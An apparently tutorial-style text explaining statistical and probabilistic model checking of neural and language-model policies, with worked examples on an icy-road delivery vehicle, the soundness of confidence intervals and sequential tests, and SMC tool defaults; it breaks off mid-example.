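# Statistical Model Checking of Learned Decision Systems Under Partial Observability

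## Learned decision systems, their properties and two ways to check them

Statistical model checking (SMC) estimates how often a system meets a precisely stated requirement. An engineer runs the system many times, usually in a simulator, checks each run against the requirement, and reports the share of runs that meet it, with a bound on the error. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 2000s for protocols, hardware and other systems whose behavior involves chance. It also suits learned decision systems, in which a trained neural network or a language model picks each action, because it doesn't require knowing what happens inside the network.

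The main alternative is probabilistic model checking, which calculates the same probability from an explicit mathematical model without running the system. Both methods use the same description of a system.

### States, policies and Markov chains

A state is a full description of the system at one moment. For a delivery vehicle, it might consist of the vehicle's position, its speed and the condition of the road. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next, which depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy is the rule for choosing among these actions, and in a learned system it is usually a trained network.

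Take a vehicle on an icy road with three states: driving, arrived and crashed. The last two are final. While driving, the vehicle has two actions, with these (invented) probabilities for the next step:

| Action | Keeps driving | Arrives | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Slow | 0.95 | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |

The probability of a crash is not determined until a policy fixes how the speed is chosen. A policy that always drives at normal speed gives a Markov chain with the numbers in the first row. In general, the chain moves from state s to state s′ with probability Tr(s, π(s), s′), where π(s) is the action that the policy picks in s and Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. For a policy that picks its actions at random, Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight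 each action's transition probability by the probability of the action and add up the results. A vehicle that picks each of the two speeds with probability 0.5 at every step therefore crashes with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00525 per step.

The chain has to be built from the policy as it will run. Gross and Spieker trained a network to play a simplified climbing game in which the player has to dodge falling objects. When they made the policy always take its most likely action in each state instead of sampling one, the computed probability of a collision changed from 1 to 0.

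Such a chain can be built without inspecting the network's internals. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) uses COOL-MC, a tool that starts at the initial state, queries the network for an action in every state it reaches, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) does the same with a language model as the policy. The program turns each state into a text prompt and reads an action from the answer. The random seeds are fixed so that the same prompt always yields the same answer, and the model has no memory of earlier steps. If an agent does remember its history, each state must include that history, which multiplies the number of states.

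### Three kinds of property

A run is one execution of the system, from an initial state until the requirement can be judged true or false. A property is a precise statement about a run, and a run on which it is false is a violation. The notation comes from temporal logic. In the version that Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use, F stands for "eventually", G for "always", U for "until" and ¬ for "not". Three kinds of property matter most for safety:

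- Reaching a goal. "F arrived" is true of a run on which the vehicle arrives at some point. "¬crashed U arrived" adds that it does not crash on the way.
- Avoiding a violation within a step bound. "G≤200 ¬crashed" is true of a run with no crash in the first 200 steps.
- A safety invariant. "G ¬crashed" has no step bound, and the demand is that it hold on all runs. Katoen (2007), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, defines an invariant as a condition that is true in every reachable state.

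The choice of property can reverse a verdict. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested five small open language models on Frozen Lake, a slippery four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. Four of them fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.18 for a network trained on the task. The fifth, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, had a probability of 0, the best possible result on this measure. However, it cannot have reached the goal, because its chain had only four reachable states and the shortest route covers seven cells. Under "¬water U goal", which requires reaching the goal without first falling into the water, it would also have scored 0, the worst possible result.

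A requirement on the whole system then bounds the probability of the property. The requirement P≥0.999 [G≤200 ¬crashed] holds if a run avoids a crash for 200 steps with probability at least 0.999. A fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a year can meet this requirement and still average 100 crashes a year. An invariant that rules out crashes is false if even one possible run ends in a crash.

Katoen's *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* shows that an "always" property of a Markov chain holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on every run. A run that violates "G ¬crashed" does so after a finite number of steps, each with positive probability. The product of these probabilities is also positive, so the probability of the property is below 1. An "eventually" property, however, can hold with probability 1 without holding on every run. The vehicle in the example could keep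 driving forever, but the probability that it is still driving after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero, so a run ends with probability 1. For safety, the "always" case is the important one. A 0.999999 probability of never crashing may be excellent engineering, but it still means that the invariant is false, as would a probability of 0.9.

A property of runs is also easy to confuse with the accuracy of single decisions. In one of Gross's experiments, a network that controlled a taxi picked an optimal action in 98.4% of the states. The taxi had to finish two jobs and, until then, never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. The network met this requirement with probability 0, which a single bad choice can cause if every run includes it.

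### Solving the chain and sampling it

Probabilistic model checking turns the chain into equations. Let x be the probability that the vehicle, now driving at normal speed on ice, eventually crashes. In the next step it crashes with probability 0.01, arrives with probability 0.09 (after which it cannot crash), or is still driving with probability 0.90 and faces the same x again:

x = 0.01 + 0.90x, so 0.10x = 0.01 and x = 0.10.

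The same calculation gives 0.01 for the slow policy and 0.00525 / 0.075 = 0.07 for the coin-tossing policy. A larger chain has one equation and one unknown per state.

For a property with a step bound, the checker repeats the calculation once per step. If xₖ is the probability of a crash within k steps, then x₀ = 0 and xₖ = 0.01 + 0.90xₖ₋₁. The values start at 0.01, 0.019 and 0.0271, reach 0.0651 after ten steps, and are within one part in a billion of 0.10 by step 200. Most tools also use this repetition, called value iteration, for unbounded properties, where they must decide when to stop. Stopping when the value barely changes is risky because the remaining error can be much larger than the last change. It is nine times larger in this chain, and 9,999 times larger in a chain that keeps driving with probability 0.9999. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*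 (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that this stopping rule could produce arbitrarily wrong results, and that researchers have since developed variants with guaranteed error limits. "Exact" in this field means exact up to a small numerical error, for the model as written.

SMC estimates the crash probability by simulating the same chain many times. Each run starts in the driving state, draws a random number at each step, and stops at an arrival or a crash, after ten steps on average. Suppose that 93 of 1,000 runs end in a crash. The estimate is then 0.093, and a standard bound puts the true value within 0.043 of it at 95% confidence. A second batch of 1,000 runs might contain 108 crashes, whereas the equation yields 0.10 every time. The sampled estimate is less precise, but it requires only a program that produces runs and a test that labels each one, without the probabilities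 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 or even a list of the states.

### Memory, time and the origin of the sampling approach

Solving equations is a better choice than sampling for a model with three states, but the number of states grows with every detail added to the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, uses the example of a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. With two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, the model has 90 states. The full game has around 22,500. A vehicle described by ten variables with ten values each would have ten billion states, and storing a single probability for each would take about 80 gigabytes. Building only the states that a given policy reaches helps a good deal, but the largest model in Gross's experiments still had just 16,496 states.

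This problem, known as state-space explosion, was part of the motivation for SMC. In 2002 Younes and Simmons, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, proposed a procedure that requires only the ability to generate sample runs. It tests whether a property holds with at least a given probability θ, drawing runs until there is enough evidence to decide. They acknowledged that a sampling procedure cannot guarantee the correct answer, but the user can set in advance how often it may err in each direction.

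Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated the probability itself and could calculate beforehand how many runs they needed. They compared their program with PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which n people around a table share n forks and each needs two to eat. Both programs ran on one workstation with 512 megabytes of memory.

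| Philosophers | States | PRISM (seconds) | Sampling (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 770 | 0.4 | 35 |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 12 | 125 |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 137 | 387 |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 | 531 |
| 30 | not built | out of memory | 823 |
| 100 | not built | out of memory | 8,364 |

PRISM was faster up to 20 philosophers. It could hold such enormous models only because it stores regular structure in compressed form. The sampling program kept one run in memory at a time. It needed roughly 950,000 runs in every row by the formula of Hérault and colleagues, because that number depends on the desired error and confidence, not on the number of states. Its running time grew because each run had more steps and each step took longer to simulate.

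The two columns report slightly different things, however. The property was that when a philosopher is hungry, somebody will eventually eat with probability 1. PRISM can decide whether this holds, but the sampling program gave an estimate with an error of 0.01, which cannot distinguish a probability of 1 from 0.995.

Sampling also has two requirements. First, every run must end or reach a point where the property is decided. PRISM's manual page *Statistical Model Checking* gives the simulator's default limit as 10,000 steps, after which an undecided run counts as an error. Second, no choices may be left open, because a random run of an MDP is not well defined until something picks the actions. If a user samples an MDP anyway, PRISM picks among the available actions with equal probability and displays a warning. In a learned system, the trained policy makes the vehicle's own choices, but those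 of other drivers may still be open.

### A vehicle that cannot detect ice

So far the condition of the road has been known. Now suppose that the delivery vehicle has no sensor for ice and always drives at normal speed. During testing, 2% of runs take place on icy roads. On ice a run ends in a crash with probability 0.10, as calculated above. On a dry road the probability of a crash is 0.00005 per step, which by the same equation makes 0.0005 per run. Over all test runs the probability of a crash is

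0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.0005 = 0.00249.

About four in five of these crashes happen on ice, although only one run in fifty takes place there. The ice is a hidden state, meaning a part of the state that someone or something cannot observe. The consequences depend on who or what cannot observe it.

*The policy lacks part of the state.* The vehicle drives at normal speed on ice because its input is the same on both kinds of road. If it could detect ice and slow down, its crash probability on ice would drop from 0.10 to 0.01, and its overall crash probability from 0.00249 to 0.00069. The missing sensor makes the vehicle more dangerous, but its crash probability can still be measured correctly. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance using the tool of that name, explains why. If the policy receives an observation O(s) instead of the state s, the system still moves from s to s′ with a definite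 probability, Tr(s, π(O(s)), s′). The result is again a Markov chain, so an engineer can solve it or sample it as before. The formal model of this situation is the partially observable MDP (POMDP).

*The monitor or the tester lacks part of the state.* Suppose the test log records crashes but not road conditions. After 100,000 runs it contains about 249 crashes, and 0.00249 is a sound estimate of the average crash probability. A log with road conditions would show about 200 crashes in 2,000 icy runs and 49 in 98,000 dry ones. Without road conditions, the tester cannot distinguish this vehicle from one that crashes with probability 0.00249 in all weather, and more runs do not help, because both vehicles produce the same kind of log. A monitor that estimates the danger during a trip has the same problem. Without information about the ice, it can do no better than assign 0.00249 to every run,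 which is forty times too low on ice and five times too high on a dry road. This can happen even when the policy has an excellent ice sensor, if the log omits the sensor's readings.

*Testing and deployment have different mixes of conditions.* The test distribution gives the probabilities of initial states, disturbances and hidden conditions during testing, and the deployment distribution gives their probabilities in actual use. If the company sends the vehicle to a colder town where 10% of runs are icy, the probability of a crash is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0005 = 0.01045, more than four times the figure of 0.00249 under the test distribution. Only the mix of icy and dry runs has changed. The error bound of SMC accounts for random variation among test runs but not for a change in the mix. Increasing the number of test runs from 100,000 to ten million, still with 2% ice, would cut the sampling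 error to a tenth, but the crash probability in the colder town would still be 0.01045.

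## Estimating a probability from sampled runs

In an SMC experiment with k independent runs, the score Xᵢ of run i is 1 if the event of interest, such as a crash, occurs and 0 otherwise. The average score, p̂ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ)/k, estimates the event's true probability p, and a statistical method gives an interval around p̂.

Each interval comes with a confidence level 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 means 95%. The level describes the method rather than any single interval. If an engineer repeated an experiment of 1,000 runs many times, each repetition would produce a different interval, and the share of intervals containing p is the method's coverage. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if its coverage is at least 1 − δ for every possible value of p. High average coverage across values of p is not enough, because the engineer's system has a single, unknown p. If a sound method's interval also extends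 no more than ε to either side of its midpoint, the result is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the midpoint lies within ε of p with confidence at least 1 − δ.

### The Okamoto bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval

The simplest sound method rests on an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959:

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) for any λ > 0. This quantity is at least exp(λkε) exactly when the estimate is too high by at least ε, so the probability of such an error is at most the quantity's mean divided by exp(λkε). The runs are independent, so the mean is a product of k factors, one per run. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because scores lie between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(kλ²/8 − λkε). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2kε²).

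The same limit applies to estimates that are too low, so an error of ε or more in either direction has a probability of at most 2e^(−2kε²). Setting this to at most δ and solving for k gives the number of runs:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, the formula gives the error of 0.043 from the icy-road example, in which 93 runs ended in a crash.

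The formula does not contain p, so it must hold for the worst case, p = 1/2, where the scores vary most. Even in that case, it gives a larger number of runs than necessary.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probabilities of the possible crash counts. For 93 crashes in 1,000 runs, its upper end is 0.113, the value of p at which 93 or fewer crashes would have probability δ/2, here 2.5%. Its lower end is 0.076, the value at which 93 or more crashes would have that probability. The Okamoto interval for the same data is wider, from 0.050 to 0.136. Software computes the ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval as quantiles of beta distributions. For s crashes in k runs, the lower end is the δ/2 quantile of Beta(s, k − s + 1) and the upper end is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(s + 1, k − s). If no run crashes, the lower end is 0, and if every run crashes, the upper end is 1.

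To see why the interval is sound, suppose the true probability is 0.10. The interval lies entirely below 0.10 only if the count is so low that the probability of getting that count or a lower one is under 2.5%. Let c be the highest such count. All the others are lower than c, so the probability of getting any of these counts is also under 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to intervals entirely above 0.10, so the interval misses the true probability at most 5% of the time. The argument holds for every p and every k and uses no approximation. Coverage is usually somewhat above 95% because counts are whole numbers, so the probability of these low or high counts is seldom exactly 2.5%.

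The width of the interval depends on how many runs score 1, which nobody knows in advance. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the interval is widest when exactly half of the runs score 1, so a program can search for the smallest number of runs, k, that is sufficient in this case. For an error of 0.01, Budde and colleagues report that this method needs 9,701 runs, little more than half of Okamoto's 18,445.

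The Clopper-Pearson interval's advantage over the Okamoto interval is larger for rare events. Suppose the delivery vehicle crashes with probability 0.00249, and 9,701 runs contain 24 crashes. The Clopper-Pearson interval then extends from about 0.0016 to 0.0037, whereas the Okamoto interval extends from 0 to 0.016.

### The textbook interval near 0 and 1

Most statistics courses teach a different interval, named after Abraham Wald:

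p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k) at 95% confidence.

The 95% Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. For any fixed true probability p, the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the number of runs k grows, but convergence can be very slow and irregular. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the coverage exactly in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For p = 0.005, it climbs to 0.945 at 591 runs and then drops to 0.792 at 592.

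One possible outcome causes this drop. If exactly one run in 591 scores 1, the interval's upper end is 0.005006, just above the true value. If exactly one run in 592 does, the upper end is 0.004997, just below it. A count of 1 has a probability of about 15%, so adding that one run lowers coverage by about 15 percentage points. A count of 0, which occurs in another 5% of experiments, always gives an interval that misses the true value, because p̂ = 0 makes the square root zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. As p approaches 0 for a fixed number of runs, a count of 0 becomes almost certain, and coverage falls toward zero. Coverage also falls toward zero as p approaches 1.

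Textbooks try to exclude such cases with rules of thumb, for instance that kp and k(1 − p) should both be at least 5. Checking this rule requires knowing p, and Brown and colleagues showed that, however large k is, coverage is still about 0.875 or less for some values of p that meet the rule.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, textbook intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on average. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the intervals had zero width.

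Statisticians disagree on the replacement. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, as do Bowyer and colleagues, who consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. The Wilson interval is also an approximation, but its center lies closer to 1/2 than p̂ does. Its coverage is close to the stated level on average but falls short for some values of p, which is why Budde and colleagues classify the interval as unsound. Even a corrected version falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is near 0 or 1. Average coverage may well be the better standard for comparing two chatbots, but a safety requirement concerns one system, usually with p close to 0 or 1, which justifies using the wider Clopper-Pearson interval.

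### Stopping once the interval is narrow enough

A rare event may need far fewer than 9,701 runs, so one alternative to fixing the number in advance is to recompute the interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. For the textbook interval, Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that the coverage of this procedure approaches the stated level as the desired error ε shrinks to zero. Their result does not guarantee that level of coverage for any particular ε.

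The shortcut fails even with the Clopper-Pearson interval. Take the vehicle on ice, with a true crash probability of 0.10, and suppose that the engineer wants an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence. Intervals are narrower when crashes are few, so a lucky start ends the experiment early:

- If the first 36 runs contain no crash, the interval runs from 0 to 0.097 and the experiment stops. The probability of this is 0.9³⁶ = 0.0225.
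- If the first 36 runs contain one crash and the next 18 none, the experiment stops after 54 runs with an upper end of 0.099. The probability of this is 36 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵³ = 0.0135.

Both intervals lie entirely below 0.10. Together they occur in 3.6% of experiments, although the method allows only 2.5% for this kind of error. That limit would hold if the number of runs were fixed, but here the experimenter in effect has two chances to get an interval that is too low, and the runs that might have corrected the estimate never take place. For 90% confidence and ε = 0.05, Budde and colleagues calculated the procedure's total coverage and found that it is below 90% for some values of p.

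The longer an experimenter keeps sampling and checking a standard interval, the more likely it is that the interval will exclude the true value at some point. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that if sampling never has to stop, this will eventually happen with probability one.

The safest fix is to calculate k beforehand from the worst case and ignore the interval until all runs are complete. A two-step method can reduce the number of runs and still be sound. Suppose an engineer wants an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence and allots one percentage point of the 5% allowed error probability to a first batch of 1,000 runs. If 93 of them end in a crash, the 99% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.071 to 0.119. Within this interval, 0.119 is closest to 1/2 and therefore requires the most runs,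 about 4,500 new ones with the remaining four percentage points. The total is about 5,500 instead of 9,701, and the probability of an error in either step is at most 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

The second batch must consist of new runs, and its size must be fixed before it begins. If the event has a probability near 1/2, the first batch saves no runs, and the method needs more of them than a precomputed k. Other repairs allow the estimate to be checked after every run but use a stricter confidence level each time. According to Budde and colleagues, the right level becomes very hard to calculate at only a few hundred runs. Confidence sequences, which Kueffner and colleagues apply to MDPs, avoid this problem because they are valid at all sample sizes at once.

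### Testing a threshold

Sometimes we only need to know whether the probability is below a limit. Any sound interval for the probability can be used to check this. The answer is yes if the whole interval lies below the limit, no if it all lies above, and undecided otherwise. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Wald published in 1945, usually needs fewer runs and lets the analyst check the results after every run.

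Suppose that the delivery company wants a crash probability below 0.005. No test can reliably tell 0.00499 from 0.00501 with a reasonable number of runs. The user therefore sets an indifference region around the limit, say from 0.004 to 0.006, in which either answer is acceptable. Outside it, the user sets the tolerated probability of each error, say 5% for rejecting a vehicle at 0.004 or below and 5% for accepting one at 0.006 or above. After m runs with d crashes, the test compares how well the two ends of the region explain the data:

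Λ = (0.006ᵈ × 0.994ᵐ⁻ᵈ) / (0.004ᵈ × 0.996ᵐ⁻ᵈ).

Every crash multiplies Λ by 1.5, and every run without a crash multiplies it by about 0.998. If Λ reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, the test rejects the vehicle. If it falls to 0.05/0.95 = 1/19, the test accepts it. Many tools add logarithms instead of multiplying, and *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) presents the test in this form. A vehicle that never crashes passes after 1,465 runs, and each crash adds about 202 crash-free runs to the number it needs to pass.

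The average number of runs in the test depends on the true probability. For the delivery vehicle, at 0.00249, the test takes about 3,000 runs on average. For a vehicle at exactly 0.005, it takes more than 10,000 on average, and the two possible results are close to equally likely. A test with a fixed number of runs would need roughly 13,000 for any vehicle to achieve the same two error levels.

Checking Λ after every run does no harm because its limits already allow for this. If the crash probability is 0.004, the mean of Λ is 1 after any number of runs, and the probability that this ratio ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. This is slightly more than the 5% that the user asked for because Wald's limits are approximate. *Statistical Model Checking: An Overview* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) gives an example with tolerated errors of 20% and 10%. The error rates are guaranteed not to exceed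 22.2% and 12.5%, and in 10,000 simulated tests they were no higher than 17.5% and 8.2%.

A pass only means that the crash probability is probably below 0.006, the upper end of the indifference region. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound under this interpretation, with the region serving as the error ε.

### Expected rewards

Many requirements concern an average, such as the mean delivery time or the mean cost of repairs, instead of a probability. Researchers call such a quantity a reward, even when lower values are better. Each run produces a number that may be larger than 1 and often has no known upper limit.

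Without such a limit, no method can produce a sound and finite upper end for the interval. Suppose that every observed trip costs 10 euros. In a second, otherwise identical system, one trip in a million ends in an accident that costs 100 million euros, which adds 100 euros to the mean. In 99% of experiments with 10,000 runs, the accident never occurs and both systems produce the same data. A sound upper end would have to be high enough for both systems, but the accident could also cost a billion euros or a trillion, so no finite number is high enough. Taking more runs does not help, because an even rarer and costlier accident is always possible. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, a review of the field, note that worst-case coverage can fall to zero if the mean is known only to be finite.

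This cannot happen with probabilities, because an event with probability one in a million can change a mean of zeros and ones by at most one in a million.

The usual confidence interval for a mean can fail badly when rewards are rare. In one small Markov chain, a run earns a reward of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and nothing otherwise, so the mean is 1. Budde and colleagues took 500 runs at a time and computed the nominal 95% interval, which is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. This happens because, with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, none of the 500 runs earns the reward. The average and the standard error are then both zero, and the interval is a single point at 0.

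If the reward is known to lie between a and b, sound methods exist. Hoeffding's inequality extends the Okamoto bound to this case by multiplying its error by b − a. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) makes better use of the data. It concerns the whole distribution of the reward, that is, for every value x, the share of runs with a reward of at most x. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the observed share differs from the true one by no more than

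Δ = √(ln(2/δ)/(2k))

at all values of x simultaneously. The lowest mean compatible with the data results from replacing the largest rewards, a share Δ of all runs, with a. The highest results from replacing the smallest rewards, again a share Δ, with b.

For example, suppose that 1,000 trips all take 10 minutes and that no trip can take more than 200. At 95% confidence, Δ is 0.043. The lower end of the interval is 0.957 × 10 + 0.043 × 0 = 9.6 minutes, and the upper end is 0.957 × 10 + 0.043 × 200 = 18.2. Hoeffding's interval runs from 1.4 to 18.6, which is twice as wide. This example is the best case for DKW, but its interval is never wider than Hoeffding's. In the chain with the rare reward, 500 runs without a success would give an interval from 0 to about 61. That interval is correct but not very informative for a mean of 1, which reflects how little information 500 runs provide about an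 event with a probability of one in 1,000.

Budde and colleagues also tested the methods on 44 combinations of model and property from a standard benchmark collection. For each, they repeated a 1,000-run experiment 5,000 times at 95% confidence. Coverage of the textbook interval was significantly too low in 10 of the 44 cases, with a minimum of 0.908. With Chow-Robbins stopping, it was significantly too low in 16, with a minimum of 0.723. Coverage never fell short with the Hoeffding and DKW methods, but their caution requires more computation. When Budde and colleagues specified the desired error instead of the number of runs, Hoeffding's method exceeded a ten-minute limit in 39 of the 44 cases.

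The limit b has to come from knowledge of the system. If a property ends after c steps and no state has a reward above r, then (c + 1)·r is always a valid limit. A reward that accumulates until the system reaches a goal, however long that takes, also has a theoretical limit in a finite model, but it is astronomically large even for five states, so in practice the runs give only a lower bound on the mean. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 17 billion states, in which a collector draws four coupons at a time until they have all 15 kinds. The true mean is 12.82 draws. The interval was [10.08, ∞) with 100 runs and [11.82, ∞) with 1,000 runs.

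The same runs did yield a finite interval for a quantile, because a rare, extremely long run hardly changes a quantile. The number of draws that suffices in 30% of cases was between 10 and 11. A requirement is much easier to check by sampling if it can be stated as a quantile, such as "95% of deliveries take at most 40 minutes", instead of as a mean.

### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods for estimating probabilities in the SMC tools available in 2024. The user either sets the number of runs or sets the desired error and lets the tool decide when to stop. A dash means the tool does not appear to offer the option.

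| Tool | Fixed number of runs | Fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| COSMOS | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Chow-Robbins |
| FIG | Wilson | Student's t, checked repeatedly |
| HYPEG | – | Student's t, checked repeatedly |
| MODES (older version) | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
| MultiVeStA | – | Chow-Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | Student's t, checked repeatedly |
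| SBIP | Textbook normal interval | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper-Pearson (sound) | Clopper-Pearson, checked repeatedly |

Five of 8 tools used a sound method when the number of runs was fixed, and three of those five used the wasteful Okamoto bound. Only 2 of 10 used a sound method when the error was fixed. Student's t interval is a small-sample variant of the textbook interval and has the same weakness near 0 and 1. Chen's method achieved its nominal coverage in every case calculated, but nobody has proved that it always does. The second column matters because a tool can combine a sound interval with an unsound stopping rule, as UPPAAL SMC does.

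These are defaults, and several tools offer alternatives. MODES now uses Clopper-Pearson with a precomputed number of runs for probabilities, and DKW for rewards when the user fixes the number of runs. A published SMC result is therefore hard to judge unless it is reported with the method, the number of runs and the stopping rule as well as the confidence level.

### Conditions that every bound needs

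All of these guarantees are proved for independent scores drawn from one fixed distribution. If the experiment's scores don't meet these conditions, even a sound method can fail.

The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent runs. Suppose a simulator saves time by drawing the weather only once per batch of 100 runs, with a 2% chance of ice. An experiment with 10,000 runs then has only 100 weather draws. The probability that none of them is icy is 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13, and in that case about five runs crash. The upper limit of the interval for five crashes is 0.0012, less than half the true crash probability of 0.00249. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true probability in at least about 13% of experiments. Language model benchmarks have similar clusters when several questions refer to the same text. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters does not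 restore the stated coverage when there are few questions.

The interval applies only to the distribution that generated the runs. If the engineer discards runs in which the simulator froze, the result describes only the remaining runs, which may be easier. There is no single p to estimate if the policy keeps learning during the experiment, or if the system is an MDP in which some choices are still open.

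The property should be one that a finite run can decide, because cutting off undecided runs distorts the estimate. On ice, about 35% of runs are still in progress after ten steps. If an engineer stops there, the estimate approaches 0.065 when these runs are counted as safe and 0.41 when they are counted as crashes. The true value is 0.10, and sampling more ten-step runs would not correct the error. A checker can safely end an undecided run only when the system has entered a part of the model that it can never leave. This is easy to recognize if that part is a single final state, such as "arrived". For larger parts, the checker has to remember the states it has visited, which can cancel the memory savings of sampling, and it has to reserve part of δ for the possibility that it has misjudged where the run is trapped.

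## Checking neural policies and language models by simulation

Once a network is trained and its weights are fixed, its runs can supply the independent scores that the interval methods require. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) uses this to check neural policies. An MDP describes the environment, and the network makes the choices that the MDP leaves open. (Timo Gros, the first author, is not Dennis Gross of COOL-MC.) *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applies SMC to learned controllers for a mountain car, a two-legged robot and a magnetic levitation system.

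### Deep statistical model checking

For the delivery vehicle on ice, one run works as follows:

1. The simulator starts in the state "driving" and passes a description of the state to the network.
2. The network returns an action, for example "normal speed".
3. The simulator looks up the probabilities for this action (0.90, 0.09 and 0.01) and draws a random number to pick the next state.
4. If the vehicle is still driving, the simulator queries the network again. If it has arrived or crashed, the checker scores the run.

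After enough runs, the checker calculates an interval from the scores. It never examines the network's weights, so a hand-written controller could replace the network. The network may also receive only part of the state.

A network can return an action that is not available in the current state. Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, sends such a run to an extra state that it can never leave, and calls the run stalled. Substituting the available action that the network ranks highest would hide the network's defect. A stalled vehicle never crashes, so its run satisfies "G ¬crashed", and only a property that requires arrival exposes the problem.

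Gros and colleagues developed the method on Racetrack, a simplified driving task on a grid. The network controls the car's acceleration and has to get the car to the goal without hitting a wall. Acceleration sometimes fails because the road is slippery. Gros and colleagues estimated the probability of reaching the goal separately for each starting cell and displayed the results as a heat map, then did the same for crashes. An average over the whole track could hide a few cells from which the car nearly always crashes. Klauck compared such maps for several levels of noise, for networks at different stages of training, and for networks trained from the normal starting positions or from random ones.

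This detail takes many simulation runs because each cell is a separate experiment. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, a map with 300 free cells would require 300 × 9,701 runs, or about 2.9 million.

A formal model also lets us calculate the best result any policy could achieve. For the delivery vehicle on ice, the best policy is always to drive slowly. If the network always drives at normal speed, its crash probability is 0.10, of which its choices account for 0.09 and the ice for 0.01.

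The guarantee applies to the actual network, but only in a modeled environment. If the real road is more slippery than the MDP assumes, the interval does not account for the difference. Klauck also describes MoGym, which trains a network on a formal model and checks it on the same model. This at least prevents accidental differences between the training and test environments.

### Exact chains and interval abstraction

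With a formal model, an engineer can also skip sampling by having COOL-MC build the policy's chain and Storm solve it. The largest chain in Gross's experiments had 16,496 states and took one query per state. Sampling 9,701 runs of ten steps each would take about 97,000 queries and leave an error of up to 0.01, so the exact method is clearly better for models of this size. For a policy that reaches ten billion states, the exact method would need ten billion queries, and sampling would be better. The exact method also requires a finite set of states. If the vehicle's position is continuous, almost every run visits new states, and the construction never ends.

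One solution is to group states into regions. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) describes a method by Bacci and Parker that represents the network and its environment together as an MDP or an interval MDP, which PRISM can check. An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. The checker calculates the lowest and highest probability of a crash that these ranges allow.

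Suppose that a region contains some positions where the network drives at normal speed and others where it drives slowly. In each step, the probability of a crash is then between 0.0005 and 0.01, and the probability of arrival is between 0.0495 and 0.09. The worst case within these ranges combines the higher crash probability with the lower arrival probability, which gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495) = 0.17.

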